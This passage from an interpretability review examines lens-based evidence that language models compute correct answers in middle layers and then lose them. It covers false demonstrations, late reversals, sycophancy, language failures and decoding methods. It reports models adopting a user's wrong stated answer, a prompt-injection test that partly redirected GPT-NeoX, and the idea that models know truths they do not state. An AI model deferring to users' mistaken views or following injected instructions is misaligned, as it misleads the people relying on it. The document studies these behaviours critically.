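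More than 60% of the gap remained. Other heads may contribute, or zeroing may itself have harmed the model by producing unusual states. Zeroing the five heads also helped less with other misleading prompts, closing 31% of the gap with random labels and 15% when half of the labels were correct.

### The same pattern with a fitted lens

The logit lens doesn't work on BLOOM or GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on these models with the tuned lens. On a three-label logical inference dataset, when the prompt contained wrong demonstrations, calibrated accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer of BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, then fell to chance by the last layer.

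The replication shows that overthinking occurs with more than one readout. But it is weak evidence about what the models know, because even the best layer was right less than half the time, and random guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time. The replication is also not fully independent, since Halawi and Steinhardt co-wrote the paper.

The tuned lens can also predict an answer before the model has computed it. In ordinary text, a label after a statement is more often right than wrong, so if the hidden state contains the statement's meaning but nothing yet about the false demonstrations, the lens will tend to predict the true label.

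### A perfect score in the middle layers

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, May 2026) reports a much larger reversal. Liu gave models eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog, such as "barks, fetches sticks". The control prompts used both labels equally often. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens's accuracy was about 100% at layers 9 to 11 in both conditions. By layer 14, it had fallen to 0% with the identical labels and 49% with the balanced ones.

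Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer in its middle layers and then overrides it. But the perfect score also falls by half on the control prompts, which contain nothing that should push the model away from "dog". A score of 49% is what a coin flip would give. Either the later layers override a reliable answer half the time even when the examples are fair, or the 100% score did not reflect reliable recognition.

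The scoring makes the second possibility serious. Lens accuracy is measured only on descriptions of dogs, and a reading counts as correct if "dog" is more probable than "cat". Suppose that at layer 10 the lens adds 4 to the score of "dog" on every prompt, and the state never changes the difference between the two words' scores by more than 3. Every dog description would then count as correct in both conditions. Every cat description would count as wrong, but the measure doesn't include them.

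Liu replies that both conditions use the same lens and the same target word, so a bias in the lens can't explain the difference between them. This is right for the upper layers, where one condition reaches 0% and the other 49%. But it doesn't rule out bias in the middle layers, where the two conditions don't differ and the claim depends on the 100% figure itself. Liu did reverse the labels, putting "dog" on every demonstration and testing on cats, but checked only the models' outputs. Decoding the middle layers on those prompts, or applying calibrated accuracy as Halawi and colleagues did, would show whether the lens is simply biased toward "dog".

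Llama-3.2-1B got at least 90% of such questions right without any demonstrations, which is some evidence that the recognition is real. But a constant preference for "dog" would also raise this score if it covered only dogs.

The patching results don't depend on the lens. For each description, Liu replaced the attention outputs at the last position with those from a control run on the same description. Patching five layers of Llama-3.2-1B closed 89% of the gap between the two conditions. In Pythia-1B, the smaller model where Liu did most of the work, patching three layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, against 0.443 in the control.

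This is strong evidence that attention carries the effect of the labels to the answer. But the patch raises accuracy only to the control's level, about half, so it doesn't uncover a perfect answer from the middle layers. It also brings in information from a prompt with better examples, so it doesn't show that removing an override would let an existing answer through. Zeroing the two heads in Pythia-1B that most directly favoured the misleading label did not bring back "dog", and it lowered accuracy in the control. The five heads in GPT-J are better evidence that the influence can be removed.

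### Whether the demonstrations have arrived yet

Halawi and colleagues conjecture that a model given harmful context "knows" the right answer but "says" the wrong one. A more modest explanation is that the middle layers haven't yet processed the demonstrations. The model can recognise a review as positive from the review alone, but to copy the pattern in the demonstrations it must work out the class of each one, compare it with its label, and move the result to the last position, which may take more layers. An early reading would then be the answer the model gives before it uses the demonstrations, much as the backdoored image network was mostly right before the white square took effect.

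Halawi and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the model encodes whether a demonstration is correct only after the critical layer. The late position of the copying heads fits this hypothesis. On this account, the false evidence hasn't yet reached the middle layer, so that layer isn't resisting it.

However, the account can't fully explain the results at layer 16 of GPT-J. With the late layers zeroed, accuracy was 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with permuted ones. This 16-point difference is more than half of the full model's 28-point difference, so the false labels had already caused much of the loss in accuracy at the layer that looks more truthful. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two conditions separate as early as layer 3. Three of the five layers in Liu's patch (7, 9 and 10) also come before the fall in accuracy. Both conditions score about 100% before that fall, so accuracy can't show how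 strongly the labels are already affecting the model.

Comparing the middle-layer reading with the result from a prompt without demonstrations would help show whether the false demonstrations have affected it. If the two agree on individual reviews, the demonstrations have probably had little effect by that layer. Activation patching could provide stronger evidence. A researcher could copy the state at the last position after layer 13 from a run with permuted labels into a run on the same review with correct labels. If the output then moved towards the wrong label, the copied state must already have carried the influence of the false demonstrations. If the output stayed the same, that influence enters in the later layers. The lens's accuracy alone can't distinguish between these two cases.

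### Whether the model is answering the right question

Under the second rival explanation, later layers do replace the true label, but this is not an error. After 40 favourable reviews that are all labelled "Negative", the most sensible continuation of a 41st is "Negative". A person who understood the pattern would also write "Negative", without changing their mind about the film.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) prompted models with sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=", where the answer that fits the pattern is 7. Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, got 86% of such problems right after 16 examples. Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 to a small group of attention heads, many of them in late layers, and propose that earlier layers first compute the ordinary sum. When they replaced the outputs of six of these heads with those from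 a run on ordinary addition, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

They also added the combined output of nine such heads to the state in a prompt where the model should repeat a number. This shifted the scores from that number towards the next one up. One of the nine heads works partly by lowering the score of the unshifted number. So a late component can suppress a true answer while helping to solve the problem correctly, and a measure that counted "6" as the truth would record this as overthinking. The same mechanism contributes to useful tasks such as addition in base 8, so removing it to make a model more truthful could also make it less capable.

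On one sentiment dataset, Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Under incorrect demonstrations, accuracy still fell in the late layers, but now no intermediate layer did better than chance. They conclude that the real meaning of the labels matters, because a model that was only learning a new code would behave the same way with both pairs of labels. This shows that the accuracy at intermediate layers comes from what words like "Positive" already mean to the model.

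The late fall with "A" and "B" supports the opposite point, because neither letter means praise until the prompt gives it that meaning. A prompt that uses "B" for good reviews is no more false than one that uses "A", and the model can get the task right only by following the demonstrations. As it learns the new code, its accuracy measured by the original code falls, which also counts as overthinking in the experiment. A late fall in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the model is imitating a falsehood or successfully learning the task.

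Prompt injection, the insertion of instructions to ignore the task, has the same ambiguity. Halawi and colleagues added an instruction to output "NONE" and found that GPT-NeoX was more accurate when they stopped it at layer 20. The full model was partly following the added instruction, which is a security problem but not a sign that it no longer encoded the correct answer.

But models don't seem to follow permuted labels as consistently as this explanation would predict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations with swapped sentiment labels. Its accuracy on one dataset fell from 90.4% without demonstrations to 47.4%, and its answers matched the swapped labels 52.6% of the time. A model that consistently followed the swap would have accuracy near 0% and match the swapped labels nearly 100% of the time. On a news dataset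 with four topics, 43.9% of its answers were correct and 20.8% matched the permuted labels, so over a third were neither. These averages could combine prompts on which the model followed the swap completely with others on which it ignored it. The results may also not apply to larger models, since the paper cites earlier work in which models of GPT-3's size could adopt swapped labels and smaller ones couldn't.

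Some of Liu's results also look more like crude copying than careful reading. When seven of the eight demonstrations had the label "cat" and one had "dog", accuracy on dogs went from 0% to 100% if the "dog" example came last, but stayed at 0% if it came first. The order shouldn't matter that much if the model is inferring what the labels mean. In another test, Liu labelled the demonstrations with five nonsense words. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The low probability on "dog" is reasonable, since it never appeared as a label in the prompt.

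A layered computation can ordinarily start with a default answer and change it as evidence arrives from other positions, since only the final output has to reflect all the evidence. This counts against Liu's argument that a model drawing sensible inferences from its prompt wouldn't compute the correct answer and then discard it.

Of the three explanations, the claim that the model knows the truth and then states a falsehood has the weakest support as a general account. GPT-J's middle layers contain information about the true label that its output partly loses, and a few attention heads cause part of that loss. But the experiments don't show whether those layers had already taken the false examples into account, or whether the output was an attempt to state the truth.

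### From labels to stored facts

Classifying a review is also quite different from recalling a country's capital. The review is in the prompt, and the model only has to judge it and choose a word for the judgement. A prompt can legitimately change which word goes with which judgement, but not a fact such as the capital of Australia.

The mechanism doesn't carry over easily either. Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is Lyon and the capital of Germany is Hamburg, then continues "The capital of Australia is". If the lens shows "Canberra" at a middle layer and the model outputs "Sydney", a head that copies earlier labels can't be responsible, because "Sydney" isn't in the prompt. The model would need something closer to the rule-applying heads in the arithmetic study, with a rule such as "name a large city that isn't the capital". Calibrated accuracy would also be hard to apply,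 because it compares a label's probability across many inputs that share the same few labels, and each country has its own capital.

As with the novel in which Sydney is the capital, a researcher could ask about the real country after the list of false capitals to check, without any lens, whether the model still has the fact. The intermediate readings could then help show where in the computation the pattern of false capitals began to determine the answer.

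Many wrong factual answers occur without any false examples in the prompt. Neither attention heads that copy misleading labels nor a deliberate change in what the labels mean can explain these errors.

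## Late reversals of factual answers: causes and how to tell them apart

Suppose a prompt asks for Australia's capital and contains no false examples. A lens ranks "Canberra" first after layer 20 of 40, but the model outputs "Sydney". This reversal has at least five possible explanations, and each needs its own test, so the reversal alone doesn't show that the model had the correct answer and lost it.

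| Cause | What happened | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder error | The lens misread the state, and "Canberra" never led | Read the state with another lens, and try prompts with other answers |
| Unfinished computation | "Canberra" was a provisional guess, and information about the question was still on its way to the last position | Block attention to "Australia" after layer 20 and see whether the output changes |
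| Override by the prompt | Other text in the prompt pushed the model towards "Sydney" | Remove that text, or block attention to it |
| Late adjustment of confidence | The last layers lowered the leading answer's score, and "Sydney" overtook it | Check whether all the scores moved closer together or only the leader's fell |
| Failure of form or language | The model had the right city but couldn't give it in the form the prompt required | Keep the question and change only the required form |

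Several causes can act on the same prompt. In a late reversal, one answer ranks first at an intermediate layer and then loses that place to another, so not every difference between an intermediate reading and the output is a late reversal. Many of the studies below find information about the right answer inside the model, but few show that the right answer ever ranked first.

### One fact, asked two ways

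A wrong answer may only mean that the model never learned the fact. To rule this out, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked for facts that a model gets right with one wording and wrong with another. Llama2-7B-chat correctly completes "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". Given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continues "not clear from the provided biographical information". The researchers wrote up to four wordings for each type of fact, producing more than 30,000 prompts.

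They then used the logit lens and the tuned lens to follow three probabilities through the layers, always at the last position of the prompt:

- the right answer, on a wording that works
- the right answer, on a wording that fails
- the wrong output, on the wording that fails

When a wording produced the right answer, the tuned lens gave that answer almost no probability in the early layers, and the probability then rose steeply around layer 20 of 32. When a wording failed, the right answer's probability usually stayed low in every layer. The wrong output's probability did not rise steeply. The tuned lens often gave it some probability from the first layers on, while the logit lens showed it only in the last two layers.

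In some failures, the right answer ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. At the layer where it ranked first most often, it was the logit lens's top word on about 31% of failing prompts, compared with 78% of successful ones (both are averages over types of fact). These figures may understate how often the right answer ranks first at some layer, since different prompts can peak at different layers, but they suggest that late reversal accounts for a minority of these errors. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model usually fails to retrieve the fact at all, which makes unfinished computation the more common cause. They also found that on failing prompts, MLPs near the end of the model tended to lower the right answer's score and raise the wrong answer's.

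The researchers sorted about 200 of the wrong outputs by hand and found that only a little over half named a wrong entity. The rest were irrelevant or, like the reply about Barrow, expressed uncertainty. That reply begins with "not", a common word after "It is". The early appearance of "not" in the tuned lens may therefore be a default, like the early "the", rather than a guess about Barrow's profession.

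Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the curve of the output token's probability across layers. It multiplies the probability at each layer by a learned weight and compares the sum with a threshold. On Llama2-7B-chat, it was right 83.9% of the time with logit-lens curves, 85.4% with tuned-lens curves and 87.9% with both. On three other models, it was right 82% to 88% of the time with both curves.

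The classifier doesn't need the right answer as input, so it could be used in practice to warn of wrong answers. However, the researchers split the curves into training and test sets at random, so both sets contain the same wordings and types of fact. If one wording often produces "It is not clear", the classifier can learn what that reply's curve looks like. Its only input is the output token's curve, so it can flag an answer as probably wrong but can't show whether the right one was ever present.

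### When the reading is wrong

In a decoder error, the leading answer changes in the lens but not in the model, as in the toy example where the lens left out a constant that the last layer always adds. Programming mistakes can have the same effect. The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of why models use words that the prompt forbids, applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer. Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version.

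Normalising a state twice can change which answer scores highest. Adjusting the length of a vector that already has the right length does nothing, but normalisation also multiplies each entry by a learned scale, and a second pass applies that scale again. Suppose a state's entries are the scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney", 3 and 2, and their scales are 1 and 1.3. "Canberra" leads after one pass, with the scores in the ratio 3 to 2.6, but "Sydney" leads after the second, when the ratio is 3 to 3.38. If only the last layer is normalised twice, the plot shows a late reversal that did not happen in the model.

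The corrected version checks for every prompt that the lens at the last layer exactly reproduces the model's output. Anyone who reports a late reversal should run this check. Passing it doesn't validate the middle layers, though, because a correctly programmed lens can still misread the state there. A reading from those layers should also appear with a fitted lens, and it should change when the prompt asks for the largest city instead of the capital, as in the toy example.

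### Information that doesn't arrive

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026) asked models how often a given letter occurs in a word. The right count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet linear probes at the last token of the word recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even when the model went on to answer wrongly.

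The paper argues that the last layers suppress the right count. Its main measure is

gap = P(the model's output) − P(the right count)

computed with the logit lens on prompts that the model gets wrong. The gap widened at the end, with the final layer adding about 30 percentage points to the model's default answer in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B.

But on prompts that the model gets wrong, this gap has to end above zero. Suppose the right count is 2, and a late layer gives "1" and "2" a probability of 2% each. If the output gives them 50% and 20%, the gap has grown by 30 points, even though the right answer's probability has risen tenfold. A widening gap therefore doesn't establish suppression or a late reversal. Suppression would require the right count's own score to fall, and a late reversal would require the right count to have led at an earlier layer.

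The patching results are somewhat better evidence. In Qwen2.5-3B, taking the output of one head in the final layers from a run where the count was right and copying it into the other run made that count less likely, so this head does work against it. The effect was modest, around 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs.

Unfinished computation explains more of the results. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, than at the end of the word. Patching found no head that specialised in moving the count from the word to the end of the prompt. The model may therefore answer "1" by default because too little of the count reaches the last position. A researcher could test this by adding the probe's direction for the right count to the state there. If the model then answered correctly, the later layers can use the count but normally get too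 little of it. If the answer stayed the same, either those layers block the count or the probe reads it in a format they don't use.

### When the prompt wins

A prompt can override a model's answer only if it contains text that conflicts with what the model would otherwise answer, such as false demonstrations or a user's mistaken opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each preceded by a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always with a wrong letter. The models chose the user's letter 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%), including on some questions they would have got wrong anyway. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made almost no difference.

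To find where the opinion takes effect, the researchers applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave each of the four letters a score:

score(x) = ( z(x) − lowest z ) / ( highest z − lowest z )

where z(x) is the letter's logit at that layer. Without an opinion, the right letter pulled ahead around layers 16 to 19. With one, the user's letter pulled ahead in the same layers, and the right letter never gained a strong lead.

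Despite the paper's title, there was on average no established answer to override. The opinion seems to stop the right answer from forming, which is an effect of the prompt but not a late reversal. The score reflects the order of the letters better than the strength of the preference, since logits of 5.03, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00 get the same four scores as 23, 22, 21 and 20. The average could also hide a minority of questions on which the right letter led and then lost.

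Even within sycophancy, findings from one model may not apply to another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement on factual questions with agreement on matters of opinion, and found that Gemma-3-12B-IT represents the two in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A prompt can imply a false claim without stating it. In September 2026, Davide and Collovà, in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English, on 25 facts with five ways of introducing a falsehood about each. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, Minerva was wrong on one to four of the 25. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", Minerva answered as if the falsehood were true on 18.

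The paper describes the question as identical in all five versions, but this version asks for a population, not a capital. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital might still answer with the population of London. The result shows that Minerva rarely corrects a false assumption unprompted, but it doesn't show that Minerva accepts the assumption.

The five versions produced 29 errors. In 25 of them, the Jacobian lens ranked the true name among its top ten words somewhere between 61% and 94% of the model's depth. The true name ranked first in only five cases, so at most five fit the definition of a late reversal. Davide and Collovà take the 25 cases as evidence that the model represented the truth and suppressed it, but a word can also reach the top ten by association. "Paris", for example, is closely linked to "capital of France", and on a question about the Mona Lisa, the lens showed several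 competing painters early on.

They also removed the lens's direction for the false name ("London" in the example) at every position across the same range of layers. Human annotators, who didn't know which outputs came from which condition, judged that this corrected 11 of 25 answers and made three worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. This is good evidence that the false name causes the error, but weaker evidence that the model already had the correct answer and was suppressing it. The prompt still contains "capital of France", so the model could work out "Paris" from that after the ablation.

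Davide and Collovà report several weaknesses themselves:

- The causal test covers one model and 25 prompts, 18 of them from the version that takes the falsehood for granted.
- Their automatic scoring was unreliable, and the two annotators agreed on whether an answer was corrected in only 84% of cases.
- Removing the false name's direction in the plain unembedding worked about as well as removing the Jacobian lens's direction.
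- They did not test the base model, so they can't say whether later training caused the behaviour.

They also trained a probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 answers, which they present as proof that readable information need not control the output. The conclusion is sound in general, but this result is unsurprising, because there is no particular reason to expect a direction that separates true premises from false ones to encode the name "Paris" or "London".

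Among these studies, Rana's corrected study shows the clearest late reversal, and there the reversal is what the prompt requires. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told to complete 2,500 prompts with one word other than the natural answer. A fifth of the prompts were factual, such as "The capital of France is" with "Paris" forbidden. When the model would otherwise have given the forbidden word with a probability of at least 80%, it still used that word in 44% of its answers.

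When the model obeyed the instruction on these prompts, the logit lens showed the forbidden word's probability rising until about layer 25, then falling in the last two layers to 0.22. Without the instruction, the final probability was 0.93. When the model failed to obey, the probability kept rising and ended at 0.86. A test that scored "Paris" as the true answer would count the cases where the model obeyed as late suppression of a known fact.

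Patching supports the lens here. On a mixed sample of prompts where the model had obeyed the instruction, Rana replaced the state at the answer position with the one from a run without the instruction. Replacing it after the last layer reproduces the other run's output, and this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. Replacing it one layer earlier raised the probability by 0.24, and two layers earlier by at most 0.07. With two layers left, the model could evidently still read the instruction from earlier positions and lower the word's probability again, so most of the suppression happens in those two layers.

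The corrected paper also withdrew its explanation that the model failed because it attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". This pattern appeared in 90% of failures, but Rana also measured it in 93% of successes. Claims that late layers suppress facts need the same comparison. If the last layers also push down the leading answer on most questions the model gets right, this does little to explain a wrong answer.

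### Lower confidence in the same answer

The last layers can also make a model less certain without changing its answer. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. To measure this, researchers group answers by confidence and compute

calibration error = sum over groups b of ( n(b) / n ) · | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |

where n(b) is the number of answers in group b, n is the total, and confidence(b) is the group's average.

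In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), Singh, Goyal and Sharma applied the logit lens to three models that judged whether news articles were real or fake. In the 32-layer models, the answer appeared around layer 22. Confidence then rose above accuracy, and the final layers lowered it. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B ended with 86.9% accuracy and a calibration error of only 0.016. Singh, Goyal and Sharma compare this late correction with a similar one that Joshi, Ahmad and Modi reported in 2025 for multiple-choice questions. In 2024, Lv, Chen and colleagues described a related effect in factual recall, where the final layers lower the probability of correct answers.

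The correction is not always reliable. Singh and colleagues also used rewritten articles in which fake news imitated a reputable newspaper and real news imitated a tabloid. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, but confidence stayed near 0.95. The correction seems to depend on cues that the rewriting disrupts, so it can't be a fixed reduction in confidence.

In one proposed mechanism, certain MLP units called entropy neurons write to directions in the residual stream that the unembedding ignores. This makes the state longer without directly changing any word's score. The final normalisation then shrinks all the scores together, as in the toy model with a very large third entry, so the leading answer becomes less probable but still leads.

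An adjustment that shrinks every score in proportion can't cause a late reversal. For "Sydney" to overtake "Canberra", the last layers have to lower the score for "Canberra" in particular or raise the score for "Sydney". A researcher who sees the leading answer's probability drop can therefore compare the gaps between several candidates' logits before and after the drop. If all the gaps shrink by about the same factor, the model has become less certain without changing its answer. Removing the components that caused the shrinkage should then make the output more confident without reordering the candidates.

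### The right answer in the wrong language

A model may also retrieve an answer but fail to express it. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens showed "Ottawa", in English, in the intermediate layers, but the model answered with the Chinese name for Toronto.

The study covered 2,619 facts of 20 types, in the 12 languages that both the model and the dataset supported. When the model answered correctly, the right answer in the target language and its English equivalent both began to rise in the lens's rankings around layer 12. After layer 28 of 32, the English word fell while the target-language word kept rising. A count of exact token matches would record this as a late reversal, even though the two words, such as "Ottawa" and its Chinese name, are the same answer.

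When the model answered wrongly, the right answer still rose in the middle layers, in both languages. Wang, Adel and colleagues conclude that many of the errors arise when the model moves from a shared set of concepts into a particular language. Replacing the last layers with a linear shortcut improved both accuracy and consistency between languages, which suggests that those layers cause some of the errors. The rise is an average over many facts, so it doesn't show how often the right answer ranked first before the model gave a wrong one. Their results on a second model, BLOOM-560M, deserve less weight because the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM.

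Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, tested 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that models often fail in one language on facts they can recall in another. If a model gets Canada's capital wrong in Chinese but right in English, it may have failed to express the fact in Chinese, or the Chinese question may have been a worse cue for retrieving it. Comparing the two answers can't separate these explanations, because the question and the answer both changed language. A better test keeps the question in Chinese and asks for the answer in English. If the model then says "Ottawa", the Chinese question was enough to retrieve the fact, and the original error came from putting it into Chinese.

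### Decoding methods that bet on one cause

Overthinking suggests trusting an earlier layer over the last. DoLa, a decoding method from Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), does the opposite. It assumes that later layers add factual knowledge, and so it favours the words that have gained most since an earlier layer:

score(w) = log( p_final(w) / p_early(w) )

At each step, DoLa reads several earlier layers with the model's own unembedding and picks the one whose distribution differs most from the final one. It scores each word by the factor by which its probability rises from that layer to the final one, and a softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. Only words with at least a tenth of the top word's final probability are eligible. Otherwise a word that rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would outscore almost every other word.

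Suppose "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only two candidates:

| What the later layers do | Early "Canberra" / "Sydney" | Final "Canberra" / "Sydney" | DoLa "Canberra" / "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve part of the fact | 20% / 80% | 45% / 55% | 77% / 23% |
| Override the fact | 80% / 20% | 45% / 55% | 17% / 83% |
| Lower the confidence | 90% / 10% | 70% / 30% | 21% / 79% |

In the first row, the probability of "Canberra" has grown by a factor of 2.25, while that of "Sydney" has fallen to 0.69 of its earlier value. DoLa follows this trend and corrects the output. The second row has the same final probabilities, but the trend favors the wrong answer, and stopping early would have given the correct one. In the third row, the model's own answer is correct and the late layers have only lowered its probability, but DoLa counts this drop as evidence for "Sydney".

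DoLa's assumption that the right answer rises late fits the successful prompts of Jiang and colleagues, where it rose steeply around layer 20, but the model already answers those prompts correctly. On their failing prompts, the logit lens showed the wrong output only in the last two layers. DoLa reads its early layers in the same way, so it would tend to boost the wrong word for rising late. DoLa also contrasts the output with the layer that differs most from it, and that layer may differ only because the lens reads it badly.

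Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised LLaMA models' scores by 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Later tests have been less favourable. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran DoLa on three newer models in *Look Before You Leap*. It lowered the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA from 44.4 to 39.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.7 to 34.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but raised it from 41.6 to 43.0 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. On FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time, Llama's strict score fell from 30.0 to 16.8. They ran DoLa for comparison with their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully, but the losses on Llama and Qwen are large enough to take seriously.

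Their own method, DESCAPE, also compares the full model with a weakened one. Instead of stopping early, it sets the outputs of a block of MLPs to zero, at layers 12 to 18 in the Llama and Qwen models and 20 to 26 in Mistral. The signal for a candidate word is

δ(w) = log p(w) − log p_ablated(w)

so it is high when the word depends heavily on those MLPs. Names, numbers and other factual words had higher values than words like "the". False words, however, had extreme values more often than true ones. DESCAPE therefore gives a bonus to words with a moderately high δ and a penalty to those above a threshold. A small trained network estimates δ, which avoids running the model twice at every step.

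Suppose the ablation lowers "Canberra" from 40% to 10% and "Sydney" from 45% to 1%. Their signals are then 1.4 and 3.8. A rule like DoLa's would favour "Sydney" because it gains more from the extra computation. With a threshold of 3, DESCAPE would penalise "Sydney" and favour "Canberra". The two methods weaken the model in different ways, so each rule could work for its own comparison. But a large gain from added computation is not a reliable sign of truth.

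DESCAPE's results are uneven too. On FActScore, which checks the individual claims in a longer text, it raised Llama's score from 47.1 to 67.2, but Mistral's by 0.9 points and Qwen's by 0.1. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama's share of exact matches fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. DESCAPE also uses beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once. On TruthfulQA, beam search alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in Mistral and Qwen.

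## When a decoded answer counts as a belief

Suppose again that a lens ranks "Canberra" first after layer 20 of 40 and the model outputs "Sydney". It is tempting to conclude that the model believes the capital is Canberra but says Sydney. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The lens reads "Canberra" at layer 20.
2. The reading reflects the state and not the lens.
3. Later layers treat "Canberra" as a claim about the world.
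4. The change to "Sydney" distorts that claim and doesn't correct it.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) call a representation belief-like if it plays the role of a belief inside the model and helps explain what the model does. On this view, being belief-like is a matter of degree, and a given model may have no representation that qualifies. Some critics hold that no evidence could show that a language model has beliefs, because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to reach it. For example, evolution favoured humans who left more offspring, and humans came to track the truth as a by-product.

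### From a word to a claim

A lens reading is a word, which is not a claim by itself. "Canberra" might rank first simply because the prompt mentions Australia and cities. We can treat the word and the prompt together as a claim only if the reading changes when the question does.

The decoded word may also come from the lens rather than the model. The logit lens favours some words whatever the prompt, and a tuned lens can produce "Canberra" from a state that contains only "Australia" and "capital". Agreement between lenses with different weaknesses, such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, makes this less likely. But all the lenses use the model's final normalisation and unembedding, so their errors aren't fully independent.

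The premise about later layers is harder to support. If copying the state into another run makes the model output "Canberra", the later layers use the state, but perhaps only as the next word to write. A belief about the capital should also affect other answers, such as where the parliament meets. The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" is better evidence of a belief, because the model used the swapped concept to infer the number of legs, changing its answer from 8 to 6. But a model continuing a novel in which Sydney is the capital could also place the parliament in Sydney without believing it. To distinguish a belief from an assumption of the story, a researcher has to remove the novel from the prompt and check which answers stay the same.

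Suppose the layer 20 answer differs from the final output on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the output is right on 80 of those while the layer 20 answer is right on the other 20. We can call the 80 changes corrections and the 20 changes distortions only because we know the right answers. The later layers may be doing the same thing in all 100 cases. Anyone who counts the 20 correct layer 20 answers as beliefs should also count the 80 incorrect ones.

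The case for distortion would be good if the model also answered "Canberra" under several other wordings and researchers traced "Sydney" to a specific cause, such as attention heads that copy false labels. But most of the evidence for the belief would then come from the other wordings, and the lens would only help show where this particular answer went wrong.

Even if all four premises hold, the model may not have a single answer that counts as its belief. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two linear probes trained on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model chooses. From the middle layers on, the first probe was more accurate than the model's own answers. The second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. The first probe was trained on correct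 answers, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model. But if probes can decode both "Canberra" and "Sydney" from the same state, we could equally say that the model hasn't settled the question.

### The betting argument

The doubt that Belrose and colleagues raise about treating biased readings as beliefs rests on a general rule. A rational believer's opinion shouldn't change in a direction that someone could predict in advance:

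credence now = expected value of credence later

Suppose you are 60% sure that Canberra is the capital and are about to ask a friend. You might expect an equal chance of ending up at 90% or 30%, which averages 60%. If you expected to end up at 80% on average, you should already be at 80%.

Someone whose average probability for a word differs from the word's actual frequency will accept losing bets. Suppose a lens gives "Canberra" an average probability of 1% across a large set of texts in which it is the next word 5% of the time. At a price based on that average, a ticket that pays a dollar whenever "Canberra" comes next would cost one cent and return five cents on average. The buyer would profit without reading any of the texts. The logit lens's biases allow bets of this kind.

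One reply is that a forward pass involves no new evidence, because the whole prompt is there before the first layer runs and everything after that is computation. Someone working out 17 × 24 might first think "about 400" and then arrive at 408 without learning anything new about the world. An ideal reasoner would get 408 at once, but we don't usually say that people have no beliefs while they calculate. Herrmann and Levinstein consider how a model's beliefs might change through training and reading new text, and they doubt that belief requires any particular rule for change over time.

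This reply weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. If your first estimates always came out 10% too low, you could improve them by adding 10%, with no new evidence and hardly any calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), whom Belrose and colleagues cite, apply a betting standard to this kind of uncertainty about unfinished calculations. The last position also receives something like evidence during the pass, since attention brings in information from earlier words.

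The other reply is that the tuned lens has little bias, so its readings might pass as beliefs. But its training produces that result. Suppose a lens has an adjustable constant c(w) for each word's logit, and we train it to minimise the KL divergence of the model's output from its readings. The slope of the loss with respect to that constant is

average lens probability of w − average output probability of w

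Training has converged when every slope is zero, so every bias is then zero too. This holds only approximately for the real tuned lens, which has fewer constants than words and applies a normalisation after the constants. Even a lens that ignored the state could be unbiased, so being unbiased is not enough to make a lens's readings beliefs.

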